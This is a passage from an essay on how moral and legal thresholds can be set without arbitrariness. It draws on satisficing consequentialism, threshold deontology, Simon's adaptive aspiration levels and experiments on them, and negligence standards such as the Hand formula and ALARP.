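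Weber answers the complaint about tiny differences by noting that classical utilitarianism has the same feature. If the best option is worth 100, maximizing forbids one worth 99.99. A maximizer therefore can't use this complaint against satisficing, though a scalar consequentialist, who draws no line, can use it against both views. Weber adds that someone who dislikes a verdict near the line may be objecting to the line's location, and can move it. That is true, but options that differ only slightly in value will still get opposite verdicts at the new line.

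A better answer is to make crossing the threshold matter less. In *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, Floris and Timmer (2025) discuss a similar problem about which beings matter morally and how much. Many theories say that a being has moral status if it has enough of some property, such as cognitive ability. Critics ask why level 5 should be enough when level 4 is not. Floris and Timmer conclude that such thresholds are arbitrary and that we can't do without them. They propose that crossing a threshold should make only a moderate difference, and that any large difference between two beings should come mainly from how far each is from the threshold.

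Applied to satisficing, this keeps the threshold at 80 but makes an option worth 79 only slightly wrong, while interfering, at 20, is seriously wrong. Floris and Timmer argue that, in its original setting, the proposal forces people to give up either the belief that all persons are equal or the belief that persons have a much higher status than other animals. The problem is smaller for a satisficer, who only has to accept that some wrong acts are hardly worse than some right ones, which a consequentialist should believe anyway.

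### Vague lines

Another common reply is that the line is vague. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2024), a philosopher compares "overdemanding" to "heap". No single grain turns a few grains into a heap, and presumably no single dollar turns a reasonable demand into an excessive one. The speaker concludes that we should accept the vagueness and admit that the demandingness objection can't give exact guidance.

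Floris and Timmer separate vagueness from arbitrariness. A threshold is vague if some levels clearly reach it, others clearly don't, and there is no fact of the matter about those in between, however much we know. It is arbitrary if we lack sufficient justification for putting it at one level rather than another. The difference affects what people should do. If the threshold lies vaguely between 60 and 80, a cautious agent can aim above 80. That caution doesn't help if nobody can justify putting the vague range there rather than between 30 and 50.

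Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, makes the same point about killing. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as murder, are wrong in themselves, even when they would have the best results. Many also think that such acts can stop being wrong when enough is at stake. Ellis imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless the agent murders someone. Most of these deontologists would call the murder wrong if it saves one hostage, and Ellis supposes that they would permit it if it saves 400. So the murder must become right at some number in between.

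Ellis grants that murder could shade gradually from wrong into right as it saves more people, as red shades into orange. Between a murder that saves 56 people and one that saves 57, we can imagine one that saves 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But Ellis argues that placing the change roughly between 50 and 60, or between 7 and 20, is just as arbitrary as naming an exact figure. People can say roughly where red ends because they agree widely about colours. Ellis denies that agreement could settle the moral question, because people have to be able to ask whether their whole group is mistaken. If everyone agreed on 50 and nobody could say why, their agreement would be a mystery and would not justify the cutoff.

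This argument is convincing about vagueness but too dismissive of agreement. Most of the arguments for and against satisficing rely on widely shared judgments about drowning children and runaway trolleys, and people often can't give a deeper reason for those either. Such judgments can be mistaken and still count as evidence. Vagueness, however, provides no evidence about where the line is. It helps only with the complaint about tiny differences, by removing the exact point at which an act becomes right.

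### What the line is for

Norcross doubts that consequentialists have any use for a threshold between wrong and right action. In a case that Chappell discusses, either Joe gives an extra $500 to effective charities or Jane gives an extra $499. Even if only Jane's gift would move the giver from acting wrongly to acting rightly, a consequentialist should still prefer Joe's, because it does more good. If getting Jane over the threshold isn't worth even one dollar less for charity, it is hard to see what the threshold adds.

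In *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, Kagan finds Norcross's arguments against maximizing and satisficing accounts of rightness unpersuasive. Chappell offers one explanation of where the argument about Jane goes wrong. Whether she acted rightly can be a real fact about her, and can matter to what we should think of her, without making the outcome any better. He thinks thresholds look arbitrary mainly because nobody has said what they mark, and he suggests two things they might mark.

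One is that the line marks a balance of reasons. Suppose people have moral reasons to help others and separate reasons of self-interest, which together allow an agent to give their own welfare three times the weight of anyone else's. In the six-option example, moving from doing nothing to efficient help benefits others by 55 and reduces the agent's welfare by 5, which counts as 15, so the agent must help. Moving from there to the great sacrifice benefits others by another 25 and reduces the agent's welfare by 15, which counts as 45, so the agent may stop at efficient help. If there are facts about how strong these reasons are, those facts determine the multiplier. But a utilitarian who thinks that everyone's welfare provides equally strong reasons can't accept a multiplier of three.

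Chappell prefers to say that the line marks where blame becomes warranted. This explains why there are two classes, since we either blame someone, however slightly, or we don't. Norcross objects that punishing people or expressing blame is itself an act whose consequences may have little to do with what the person did. Chappell agrees, and imagines a demon who rewards people for blaming someone who has acted perfectly. Expressing blame would then be useful, but the person still wouldn't deserve it, just as it can be useful to look frightened when nothing is dangerous.

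Chappell takes the division from a theory about which emotions are fitting, so the theory of good outcomes doesn't have to supply it. That seems to answer Norcross's complaint, if a consequentialist can accept standards for emotions that don't depend on the emotions' consequences. Chappell compares these standards with standards for beliefs. Few consequentialists think that the evidence supports a belief whenever holding it would be useful.

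### How much concern is adequate

Chappell sets the effort ceiling at the effort an agent would need to act with adequate moral concern. He describes concern as a combination of how much someone values other people's welfare and how much effort they will make to promote it. Both come in degrees, so we can ask why this much concern is adequate when slightly less is not, just as we can ask why a cutoff should be 20 percent rather than 19.9 percent.

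How much this matters depends on the options. To simplify, suppose that adequate concern means giving a stranger's welfare at least a certain fraction of the weight one gives one's own. In the six-option example, an agent who uses any fraction between 1/11 and 3/5 will choose efficient help. People who disagree widely about adequate concern can therefore agree about what this agent must do.

Such disagreements matter much more where the options form a continuous range. Suppose a donor has an income of $50,000, their welfare rises with the logarithm of income, and each dollar they give does the same amount of good. The sum they may keep is then inversely proportional to the fraction. If they may keep $40,000 when the fraction is one hundredth, they may keep only $20,000 when it is two hundredths. They have to give $10,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second, and it is not obvious that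 we could distinguish these standards using any theory of blame.

Chappell could say that philosophers who write about blame have to draw this line anyway, so a satisficer who borrows it adds no new arbitrariness. Some evidence also helps to place the line, such as whether the people affected could reasonably resent how someone treated them. But he also thinks that if we are confident about how much effort morality can require, we may use that judgment to decide how much concern is adequate. This is a normal way to build a theory, but it means blame is not a wholly independent source for the threshold. People who disagree about how much the affluent must give are likely to disagree about how much concern is adequate too.

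Some critics object that the approach is circular, because we have to know that an act is wrong before we can blame anyone for it. Chappell replies that blame may be the more basic notion, and that he finds it easier to grasp than permissibility. If he is right, the approach isn't circular, but the donor still doesn't know how much to give.

The complaint about tiny differences depends on how blame changes near the cutoff. If blame fades gradually to nothing, someone who gives a dollar too little deserves almost none. But Weber, who thinks moral blame is always serious, denies that it can fade this way. On that view, one dollar can separate a blameless donor from one who deserves serious blame. Chappell's version is easier to defend here, because it seems harsh to blame anyone seriously over a dollar.

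Chappell's theory also gives Bradley only part of what he asks for. It explains why the ceiling is higher for a selfish agent than for a kind one. Chappell also wants the ceiling to vary with the stakes, but Weber objects that Chappell doesn't explain how it would, and that his definition of the ceiling seems to rule this out.

### A fair share of a joint task

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy doubts that there is a principled limit on how much each person must sacrifice. He instead derives a limit from cooperation, under which each person owes only the share they would owe if everyone contributed.

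Suppose an urgent need would cost $200,000 to meet, and 1,000 equally well-off people could meet it together. Each person's share is $200, and it stays at $200 even if 900 of them refuse to contribute. If the need cost twice as much to meet, each share would be $400.

This answers the complaint about the number better than Chappell's theory does, because the share follows from the size of the need and the number of people who can help. It also gives a rule for how the threshold varies. Someone still has to decide who belongs to the group and whether members owe equal sums or equal sacrifices. If 200 of the 1,000 are too poor to contribute, the share for the rest rises to $250. But these are questions about fairness, and people can give reasons for their answers more easily than they can for choosing 20 percent over 19.9 percent.

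Murphy can also explain why falling short is wrong and not merely worse. Someone who pays less than their share leaves others with more to do or leaves needs unmet. But this explanation appeals to fairness between people as well as the value of outcomes. It also leaves the jump from wrong to right between paying $199 and paying $200.

The main objection is that a cutoff can be derived in a principled way and still be wrong. Suppose two bystanders see two children drowning, and each could easily save both. If both did their part, each would save one child. When one of them walks away, Murphy's principle seems to let the other save one child and leave the second to drown, because a second rescue would be more than a fair share. Few people would accept that conclusion.

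### Weighing unlike things

The dispute about satisficing closely resembles an older one about deontology. Moore (2018) reports in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* that Larry Alexander worries thresholds are hopelessly ad hoc in a deontological theory. The worry is that the theory's defenders add them to escape devastating counterexamples, although nothing else in the theory supports them. Jamieson and Elliot say much the same about satisficing, which they think people adopt mainly to protect consequentialism from the demandingness objection. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes a similar charge against deontologists who say that an agent may act if the probability of violating a moral constraint is low enough. Critics ask where that cutoff comes from.

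Ellis states the problem as a conflict between four claims: (1) there is some number of lives saved at which the murder becomes right; (2) nobody can specify that number in a way that isn't arbitrary; (3) the number separates right from wrong; and (4) the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary. The four claims can't all be true, so a deontologist who accepts thresholds has to reject at least one.

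Some say the number exists but we don't know it. Ellis thinks this would make sense in a debate about when a foetus becomes a person, because there might be facts about persons that we haven't grasped. But it is hard to imagine what we could learn about the deaths of 27 hostages that would explain why 27 is enough and 26 is not. Others say that a wise person would use judgment. Ellis replies that judgment requires considerations to weigh, and that nobody has said which ones are relevant to the choice.

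Ellis objects that deontologists have to weigh unlike things. They don't derive the wrongness of murder from its consequences, so they have no common scale for weighing it against the lives saved. Ellis contrasts this with speeding. A driver may have a good excuse for breaking the limit on an empty road if the passenger is having a heart attack. People will disagree about exactly when such an excuse is good enough, but they know what kind of consideration counts, because both the speed limit and the excuse are about protecting people from death and injury.

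Satisficing is in a better position than deontology if burden means lost welfare, because the agent's loss and others' gains are then on the same scale. But without further argument, that scale supports only a one-to-one exchange rate between the agent's welfare and anyone else's, which leads back to maximizing. A rule that lets the agent keep one unit of welfare unless sacrificing it would give others at least five needs a separate justification, such as one based on the nature of blame. If burden means effort of will, there is no default exchange rate, and the satisficer has the same problem as the deontologist.

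### Enough for a just society

In political philosophy, *sufficientarians* hold that it is especially important for people to have enough of certain goods. Several critics, including Paula Casal, ask how anyone could say where "enough" lies. In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer (2021) calls arbitrariness the most common objection to theories that use thresholds and gives two main replies.

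We sometimes know where the threshold is. If justice requires only that people be well nourished, the threshold is the amount of food that makes them so. This works when what a good does for people really changes at some point. In *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, Davies (2023) argues that there are difficulties with a broader version, which justifies a threshold by appeal to goods that everyone needs.

Timmer also replies that the exact level often doesn't matter. After the December 2004 tsunami, nobody needed a precise poverty line to see that many people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand lacked food, housing and healthcare. Timmer adds that dividing a scale into ranges is the same as putting a threshold on it, so a good reason to distinguish deprivation from sufficiency is also a good reason to accept a threshold. Officials might treat people in a disputed zone as below the line, or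 use their discretion.

This reply works less well for individual duties. A government deciding whom to help first can begin with the clearest cases. But a donor who wants to do only what morality requires will look for the exact point where they may stop, so disputes about that point always matter to them.

Sufficientarians also face a version of the complaint about tiny differences. Liam Shields imagines a threshold of 100 units of some good, with one person at 99 and another at 1. If all that matters is how many people have enough, it is better to give the first person 1 unit than to give the second person 98. Timmer answers that getting someone across the line can be one consideration among others. It might justify a small loss to the worse-off person, but not a loss this large. Robert Huseby, like some other sufficientarians, uses more than one threshold, so that his view doesn't depend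 on a single line.

Chappell avoids this problem because he doesn't think getting Jane across the line makes the world better. A satisficer who said it did would have to prefer her $499 to Joe's $500 whenever that extra value was worth more than a dollar, and Norcross's objection would succeed.

### Picking a number from a range

Ellis's own solution is to treat moral requirements more like laws. When a legislature sets a legal limit, its aim confines the limit to a range. There may be no reason to prefer one figure within that range to another, so the legislature picks one. Ellis suggests that the moral requirements we place on one another have the same source and aims as the law, and cover conduct that legal institutions can't easily control.

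If there were good reasons for people to give somewhere between 5 and 15 percent of their income, a community could settle on 10. It could choose 10 over 9.9 because people need a common figure, and 10 percent is easy to remember and check. This answers Jamieson and Elliot's complaint as they state it, because a difference of a tenth of a percent will fall within any plausible range. It also explains why a tiny shortfall can count, just as going slightly over a speed limit does.

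Chappell thinks it would be a mistake to care about a merely conventional line. He is criticizing the suggestion, which he finds in work by Norcross and Neil Sinhababu, that "right" just means better than the alternative the context makes salient. The criticism is fair against that view, because changing the topic of conversation could then turn a right act into a wrong one. A standard that people have actually adopted is different because they can plan around it, see whether others are doing their part, and resist the temptation to lower it whenever giving is inconvenient. These good consequences give a consequentialist reason to care about the standard, even though another figure would have done as well.

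The range still needs support, which Weber expects careful reflection on cases to provide. Two of the earlier cases show how this could work for the required ratio of good to burden. Saving both children from the collapsing building had a ratio of about 3.9, so if the bystander may refuse to give up their arms, the required ratio must be higher than 3.9. Efficient help had a ratio of 10 compared with doing nothing, so if the agent must give it, the required ratio can't be higher than 10. A community could then choose 5, and nobody would have grounds to complain that it didn't choose 6.

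But someone who thinks the bystander must give up both arms for the children will put the required ratio at 3.9 or below. That person's range and the community's don't overlap, so there is no number they could adopt by convention that both sides regard as justified.

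## Thresholds that rise and fall with experience

Someone who can't justify a number in advance could start with a rough one and revise it as results come in. Herbert Simon, from whom Slote borrowed the word "satisficing", thought people often choose this way. He was studying how people with limited knowledge and computing power make decisions, not what they owe one another. His threshold is an *aspiration level*, the result a chooser regards as satisfactory.

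### Simon's house seller

In Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next, so they take the first offer of at least $15,000. A price of $25,000 would be better than $16,000, but the seller never has to choose between the two.

The level also rises if the chooser finds satisfactory options easily and falls if they have trouble finding any. Simon calls this principle vague, but these changes make it likely that at least one option will eventually be good enough and that not too many will be. A chooser who keeps failing can also look for options they had not considered. Simon calls choosers more persistent the more they search for new options instead of lowering their level.

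In an appendix, Simon works out the best acceptance price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and setting the best prices from then on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the last day the seller can expect $15,000, so that is the best acceptance price on the second day. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $17,500, which is the best price on the first.

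This calculation requires almost complete knowledge of the chances of future offers. Simon thinks a real seller will start with quite a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

In a 1956 paper, he applied the idea to a much simpler decision-maker. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* describes it as an organism whose only goal is to eat, and which explores until its energy passes the level it needs and then rests.

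### Averaging old levels with new results

One way to make Simon's vague principle exact is to average the old level with the latest result:

new level = w × old level + (1 − w) × latest result

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher weight makes the level change more slowly. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) uses this rule for players who learn from their payoffs. With a weight of 0.8 and a starting level of 60, it gives:

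| Two results in a row | Level after the first | Level after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | 66 | 70.8 |
| 30 and 30 | 54 | 49.2 |

Each result moves the level a fifth of the way towards itself. After ten results of 30, the level would be about 33.

The speed at which thresholds adjust can affect whether people cooperate. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied games that include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their model, players switch actions only when a payoff falls below their aspiration level, which follows past payoffs but is occasionally disturbed at random. If the levels adjust slowly enough and disturbances are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

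The level can also apply to improvements instead of totals, as it does in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021). In that model, a manager whose firm has been declining may come to accept a further decline. For example, if a manager aspires to an improvement of 2 and performance then falls by 10, a weight of 0.8 on the old level makes the new level −0.4, so the manager would accept a decline of up to 0.4.

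### Several goals at once

The averaging rule works only if all results can be measured on a single scale. In 1962, the economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published a theory for decision-makers who have several goals and no way of trading one off against another. Selten's *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996) presented it in English.

In a lecture, Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, gives the example of a firm that cares about profit and market share. The manager sets a level for each goal and can find out whether the firm could reach both. The process then works as follows:

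1. If the combination is out of reach, lower the level for one goal, chosen in advance for this purpose, until the combination is feasible.
2. If it is feasible, raise the level for the most urgent goal by one step. If that is too much, try the next most urgent goal.
3. Stop when the combination is feasible and no level can go any higher.

The manager never asks whether a different stopping point would have been better overall.

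We can apply this to the six-option example by treating a good outcome and a low burden as separate goals. Suppose an agent first aims for a value of at least 60 at a burden of at most 5. They can raise the value threshold to 90 if the outcome is more urgent, which leads them to choose efficient help, or lower the burden limit to 2 if their own ease is more urgent, which leads them to choose small help. An agent who starts with a value of 40 and no burden can't improve on either goal without giving up some of the other, so they do nothing.

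The process never ends with wasteful help, because if the help were wasteful, the agent could still raise the level for the outcome without accepting a greater burden. But how much the agent does for others depends on the starting point and the order of urgency, which Selten's theory takes as given.

### What people do in experiments

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people stop at the first option that is good enough. They showed students a screen of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each written in words as a series of additions and subtractions. The students received the amounts they had chosen in two rounds picked at random. In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the largest amount 38 percent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round.

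Another version, with 76 students, showed how they searched. The computer recorded each student's selection at a random moment, so they had a reason to keep the best amount they had found so far selected. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the amount at which the students stopped searching:

| Amounts on the screen | Three operations each | Seven operations each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
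| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed stopping level for each type of screen correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and about 78 percent when they were complicated, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The students settled for less when the sums were harder, as Simon would expect. They also held out for more when there were more options, although the number of options makes no difference in the researchers' model of optimal search.

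This is good evidence for a stopping level but weaker evidence that experience changes it. The students knew the distribution of amounts from the start, and their performance showed no sign of learning from round to round. In an eye-tracking study by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), however, people choosing under time pressure used a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

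*The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (van Baal, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that measured the level as it changed. In a total of 3,424 simulated shopping situations, 428 participants paid a small fee to see each seller's price and repeatedly stated the most they would pay for the product. The results fit a model in which this maximum moves towards the lowest price found so far, even when that price is higher than the maximum. In van Baal's opening illustration, someone who wants to pay €600 for a refrigerator sees prices of €800 and €1,000, and ends up content to pay €720.

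Adjusting a threshold can be a mistake even by the chooser's own standards. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011) gave people a job-search task in which the best policy was to hold out for the same wage throughout. The lowest wage their subjects would accept nevertheless fell sharply as the search went on.

### When a poor record lowers the bar

An adaptive threshold would partly answer the complaint that moral cutoffs are arbitrary, because the agent's history would explain why the level is 66 and not 60. The level would also tend to stay within the agent's reach. But if the average is based on the agent's own past acts, bad behaviour makes later duties less demanding.

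Suppose an agent faces the six-option example repeatedly, with a starting threshold of 60 and a weight of 0.8. The agent ought to give at least small help, but interferes each time instead, which is worth 20. After four such acts the threshold has fallen to about 36, so doing nothing, which is worth 40, is now good enough. The agent no longer has to help, as a result of acts that were each wrong at the time.

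A good record, by contrast, raises the threshold. An agent who makes the great sacrifice seven times has a threshold of about 92, so efficient help, at 90, is now wrong. Jamieson and Elliot illustrated this unfairness with Gandhi and Madoff. Someone who always gives small help keeps a threshold of 60, so the rule never requires more of people who do exactly the minimum.

Simon's seller does not have this problem, because low offers are evidence about the market, while a donor's small gifts are mostly evidence about the donor. Someone who hopes to save a life for every $100 has a good reason to lower their target if they learn that no charity can do it, but not if they learn that a charity can and they have never bothered to give.

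A moral version of the rule should therefore respond to what the agent could have done, not to what they did. Simulations in Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi's *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) show how a level might respond to evidence in this way. A program chose repeatedly among eight options, each of which gave a reward of either 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. When the program aimed for an average of 1, which was effectively out of reach, it never settled on an option and fell further and further behind what it would have earned by always choosing the best one. A version that lowered its level in response to the rewards it observed had a smaller shortfall.

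That version calculates each adjustment from the original level, not from the last adjusted one. A run of bad luck can therefore lower the level for a while, but later evidence can bring it back up. The averaging rule doesn't retain its starting level in this way. As Shinriki and colleagues acknowledge, though, the original level comes from outside the model. In ethics, someone would have to defend that number. Also, an agent who stopped looking for better ways to help would stop finding evidence that they existed.

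### A floor, a one-way rule and other people's records

The simplest protection against a poor record is a floor. In the example, if the threshold can never fall below 50, no amount of interfering will make doing nothing permissible. The floor is a fixed level of value and has the faults of any such level, but it needs less precision than a complete standard. People who disagree about whether the threshold should be 60 or 80 may agree that it should not be below 50, and could let experience determine how far above 50 it should be.

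Another remedy is to let the threshold rise but never fall. After results of 90, 90, 30 and 30, it would stay at 70.8. This stops people from benefiting from their own neglect, but it makes the effect of a good record permanent. Someone who gave heavily while they were rich would have to meet the same standard after losing their job. The rule could also easily discourage the generosity it is meant to encourage, since doing more than the minimum would raise what people owe later.

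The threshold could instead depend on what other people achieve in similar circumstances. Then no one could noticeably lower their own duty by behaving badly, and generous people would not be penalized for their generosity. Mill's idea that duty widens as virtue becomes common works in much the same way.

The threshold can fall too low if a whole society has a poor record. If other people's results average 35, because some of them interfere, a threshold that starts at 60 falls below 40 after eight rounds, and doing nothing becomes good enough for everyone. Ellis's doubt that agreement can settle a moral question applies here too. Using the best results that comparable people achieve would help, because those results show what is possible even where most people do little. But an extraordinary sacrifice also shows what is possible, so the comparison would have to account for burdens as well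 as results.

Choosing whom to compare people with carries a further risk. Van Baal notes that sellers could exploit shoppers whose acceptable price follows the prices they see, although competition offers some protection. Similarly, a charity could raise everyone's threshold by publicizing only its most generous donors, and wealthy friends who rarely gave could lower one another's.

### A way of deciding and a standard of rightness

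Jamieson and Elliot have a more basic objection to taking a moral theory from Simon. They say his idea responds to the difficulty of working out which option is best, whereas the demandingness objection concerns the sacrifice the best option requires. They argue that a principle can be a good way to make decisions without adequately explaining what justifies them.

Simon's own example supports them. If the house seller receives several acceptable offers on the same day, they take the highest. The seller uses the acceptance price to decide when to stop waiting, but it does not make a lower offer as good a choice as a higher one already in hand. By the same reasoning, an agent might stop looking after finding wasteful help, but they would have no reason to choose it if they could also see efficient help. Some of Simon's choosers do ignore alternatives. For example, a chess player who finds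 a forced win doesn't look for another, but a second forced win would add nothing.

Simon also recognizes that we usually need a broader criterion, one that covers both decision procedures, to say whether one is more rational than the other. A maximizer can supply this criterion by recommending whichever way of adjusting aspirations does the most good over time. People then use the adjustable level to make choices, while the best available outcome remains the standard of rightness.

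If the threshold marks where blame becomes warranted, as Chappell suggests, it is harder to separate how someone decided from whether they did enough. Someone who searched conscientiously and stopped at a sensible level may not deserve blame for missing a better option. That defence depends on why they settled on that level. It applies to a donor who lowered their target after a careful search found nothing better, but not to one whose target fell because they had grown used to giving little.

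## Reasonable care in law

Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. They don't have to take every possible precaution, so judges and juries have long had to decide how much care is enough.

### The reasonable person

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English landholder built a haystack close to his neighbour's land. Decomposing hay gives off heat, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that the stack was dangerous, but he said he would take the chance. The stack caught fire and burned down two of the neighbour's cottages. The trial judge asked the jury whether Menlove had shown the caution of a prudent man, and the higher court approved the question. Menlove's allegedly limited intelligence and poor judgment did not lower the standard, so a naturally careless person owes the same care as anyone else.

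Unusual ability does affect what counts as reasonable care. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Its second Restatement of tort law (1965) says that people must use any superior knowledge, perception or judgment they have in recognizing the risks of their conduct. The third (2010) says that skills or knowledge beyond those of most people are "circumstances to be taken into account" in deciding whether someone behaved as a reasonably careful person would.

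In *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied this rule to a truck driver with 31 years of experience who had collided with a car at an intersection. A retired driving instructor testified that truck drivers should slow down by a third on wet roads and that a truck with an empty trailer takes longer to stop. The court held that the jury could judge the driver by what a reasonable truck driver with such training would have done. It said that he owed the same ordinary care as everyone else, not a higher standard, and that his knowledge was part of the circumstances.

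### Precautions worth their cost

Telling a jury to imagine a prudent person doesn't tell them what that person would consider. Judge Learned Hand listed the main considerations in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. After workers from a tug carelessly adjusted its mooring lines, the barge broke loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

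Hand reviewed a century of decisions and found no general rule about when an attendant could be absent. He concluded that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Suppose a faulty machine has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 100,000. The expected loss is 1,000, so a repair that removes the risk is worth 1,000. The formula requires the owner to make the repair if it costs 800, but not if it costs 1,500. A repair that only halved the risk would be worth 500, so the owner could refuse to pay 800 for it.

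Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that workers were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour, which made an accident more likely, but also that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse, and left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. The owner bore a third of the damage caused by the sinking.

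If B and L use the same scale, the formula requires every precaution that produces a net gain. In Weber's terms, the required ratio of good to burden is zero, which is the same as maximizing. The owner's duty is modest only because it covers a narrow range of conduct. The owner must guard against the risks their barge creates, but doesn't have to spend the rest of their money wherever it would do the most good.

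### Custom and the professions

Nineteenth-century courts often asked only whether a business had followed the usual practice. Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, quotes an 1890 decision in which the court called ordinary usage the "unbending test" of negligence. The court worried that juries would otherwise dictate how businesses operated.

Hand rejected this test in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges to New York when a gale struck, and each lost a barge. Radio weather reports would have led prudent captains to take shelter, as four other tows had done. The two captains had their own radios, but neither worked. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had broken no general custom. Hand still found the tugs at fault, because a suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and gave great protection. He wrote that "a whole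 calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end say what care requires.

A threshold based on other people's conduct can fall too low if everyone behaves badly. Courts can avoid this problem by treating common practice as evidence of reasonable care while remaining free to find that a whole trade fell short. Keating cites a 1996 New Jersey decision that most blood banks' practices in the early 1980s were negligent because the banks had not screened adequately for blood infected with HIV.

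English courts give doctors more say over the standard they must meet. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Two doctors can therefore make opposite decisions about the same patient and both meet the standard. Critics complained that the test let the profession judge itself.

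The House of Lords limited the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a judge may reject expert opinion that is not reasonable or responsible. The Lords expected judges to do this rarely. In this case, they ruled against the family of a two-year-old who had suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital.

Later cases divided the authority further. According to *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Bolam test no longer governs what doctors must tell patients. But in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the court held that the test does determine which alternative treatments are reasonable and so need discussing, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains. The cardiologist in that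 case had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient because she did not consider them appropriate. Patients are therefore entitled to hear about the reasonable options, but professional opinion largely determines which options are reasonable.

### As far as reasonably practicable

British workplace safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. If the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, the owner doesn't have to make it. Bampton (2025) notes that the owner must weigh the two before any accident happens.

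The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), presumes that employers should take a precaution unless they can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

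UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' summary of HSE's views, expresses the test with a *disproportion factor*. The employer can leave out a precaution only if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds this factor. With a factor of 3, the owner of the faulty machine must pay up to 3,000 to remove an expected loss of 1,000:

| Cost of repair | Expected loss prevented | Hand formula | Disproportion factor of 3 |
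|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | Required | Required |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | Not required | Required |
| 3,500 | 1,000 | Not required | Not required |
| 800 | 500 | Not required | Required |

The cost is what the employer pays minus any savings. If the 3,500 repair also saved the owner 600 in replacement parts, the net cost would be 2,900 and the owner would have to make the repair.

HSE has no formula for choosing the factor and says inspectors must judge each case. Its nuclear safety staff start from figures HSE gave to a public inquiry in 1987, with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) reports that the factor rises with the risk because the court in *Edwards* said cost should count for less when the risk is greater.

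A factor above 1 is stricter than maximizing if money measures everything that matters. Paying 3,000 to prevent an expected loss of 1,000 leaves people 2,000 worse off in total. Scheffler's prerogative lets agents give extra weight to their own interests, whereas a factor of 3 gives extra weight to the interests of the people at risk. A consequentialist could still defend that factor if an injury priced at 1,000 reduces a worker's welfare more than a bill for 3,000 reduces the welfare of the company's owners. A high factor also leaves some margin for error, since the chance of a rare disaster is easy to underestimate.

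Employers don't have to make work as safe as possible. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts that some accidents will happen even after an employer has done everything reasonably practicable, and that it may not be reasonable to bring old equipment up to modern standards. If a few employers adopt stricter precautions, others don't have to follow unless HSE recognizes those precautions as good practice. An employer who has voluntarily exceeded the accepted standard may return to it. If the threshold depended on an employer's past results, exceeding the standard would raise that employer's duty.

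The legal basis for gross disproportion is less secure than its long use suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Asquith also said that a gross disproportion excuses the owner, but not that only a gross disproportion does. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate.

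### Posner and his critics

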